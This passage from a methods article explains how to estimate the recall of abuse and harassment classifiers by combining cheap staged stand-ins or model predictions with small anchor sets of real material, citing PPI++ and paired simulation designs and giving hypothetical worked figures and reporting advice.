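The σ² terms are variances. If N is large, the margin depends almost entirely on how much the model's errors vary from message to message. If the model and the experts disagreed on 48 of the 400 messages, the margin would be about 3.4 points, compared with 4.7 from the expert labels alone. Without the model, the platform would have needed nearly 800 expert labels to reach 3.4 points.

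That saving may be close to the best available. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that when the judge model is no more accurate than the model being tested, such methods can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller still.

Poor predictions can make the basic method less precise than using the trusted labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, which it sets according to the quality of the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the resulting formula:

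estimate = (λ/N) Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − λ f(xᵢ)]

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the predictions. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictions are biased.

#### Can stand-ins serve as the predictions?

The basic method assumes that both sets of items come from the same population, so it can't be used with a large set of stand-ins as the inexpensive data and an anchor set as the trusted data.

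Robotics researchers have used matched pairs of real and simulated trials to correct for simulator error. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of real situations, such as a particular object in a particular position, and built a simulated copy of each. They ran the robot in all the simulations and in a few of the real situations, chosen at random. They then used the difference between the paired real and simulated results to correct the average over all the simulations. This reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%, although the simulator gave no benefit when it differed too much from reality. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same paired design.

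A version for misuse classifiers would need a staged copy of each real item. Suppose researchers write staged copies of 2,150 real harassing messages, then test a classifier on all the copies but only 150 of the originals, chosen at random. Suppose it flags 111 of those originals (74%), 126 of their copies (84%) and 85% of the other 2,000 copies. Recall is 10 percentage points higher on the 150 copies than on their originals, so subtracting 10 points from 85% gives an estimated recall of 75% on real messages.

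If the classifier gave the original and its copy different results in 23 of the 150 pairs, the margin of error would be 6.3 points, compared with 7.0 points using the originals alone. If its results on the copies were unrelated to its results on the originals, the margin would grow to about 9 points.

The gain is modest, and in misuse testing it would seldom be worth the trouble. A robot trial takes time and hardware, but running a classifier on another message takes almost no time or computing power. Anyone who can copy 2,150 real messages could usually just test the classifier on the originals. The paired design is useful mainly when that isn't possible, for example when the classifier runs on a vendor's servers and the custodian can send only a few originals there.

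Stand-ins invented from scratch have no originals, so the correction does not apply to them. If the classifier scored 92% on 2,000 invented messages, subtracting the 10 points measured on the copies would give 82%, but there would be no reason to trust that figure. For most testers, a plain anchor set is the better choice.

### Choosing and reporting the sources

These methods work best if the tester plans the stand-ins and the real test together.

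1. **Define the target.** Write down what counts as abuse, where the content will come from, and what decision depends on the result. The decision determines how much real material is necessary. An anchor set of 150 items cannot separate two products whose recall differs by three points.
2. **Check the law in every country involved.** This comes before anyone collects or makes material, because even staged images with consenting adults can be illegal to hold.
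3. **List the cases to cover.** Moderators and police can say which kinds of abuse they see and roughly how common each is. With 100 stand-ins for each kind, the margin of error on its recall is at most about 10 points.
4. **Make the stand-ins and hard negatives in the same way.** If the same people, devices and software produce both, artefacts are less likely to separate them. Keep some of the material from the developers.
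5. **Obtain an anchor test.** Fix the classifier and its threshold first. Ask the custodian how it chose the items, how many files the software failed to read, and whether it can break the results down by the cases in step 3.
6. **Report the two scores separately.** Pooling the invented detector's results on 2,000 stand-ins and 150 real images would give a recall of 90%, which hides the poor result on real abuse.
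7. **Date the set.** Give the dates of the stand-ins, the real abuse and the test, and name any generators used. Repeat the anchor test when abusers' tools or the platform's users change substantially.

A short report for the invented detector might read: "Recall was 92% (90% to 93%) on 2,000 staged images made in March 2026, and 74% (66% to 80%) on 150 seized images from 2024 and 2025. We fixed the threshold before both tests." It should also give the false positive rates on ordinary traffic and on hard negatives, on separate lines.

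#### Without any real abuse

A tester who cannot get an anchor test can still use stand-ins to find failures. If a harassment filter misses a plainly worded threat in Polish, its developers have a failure to fix, regardless of how common such threats are in real traffic.

Stand-ins are also suitable for regression tests, in which developers run the same examples on each new version to check that nothing has broken. They should compare the versions item by item. A new version might catch 64 stand-ins that the old one missed but miss 60 that the old one caught, which would raise the total from, say, 1,830 to 1,834 out of 2,000. If most of those 60 are threats against children, the developers would probably not want to release the new version.

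A test set made only of stand-ins cannot show a classifier's recall in use, meaning the share of real abuse it catches. If the classifier catches 92% of the staged examples, the tester can report that result with the date and a description of how people made the examples. Claiming that it catches 92% of real abuse requires evidence about real abuse, which the set does not contain.
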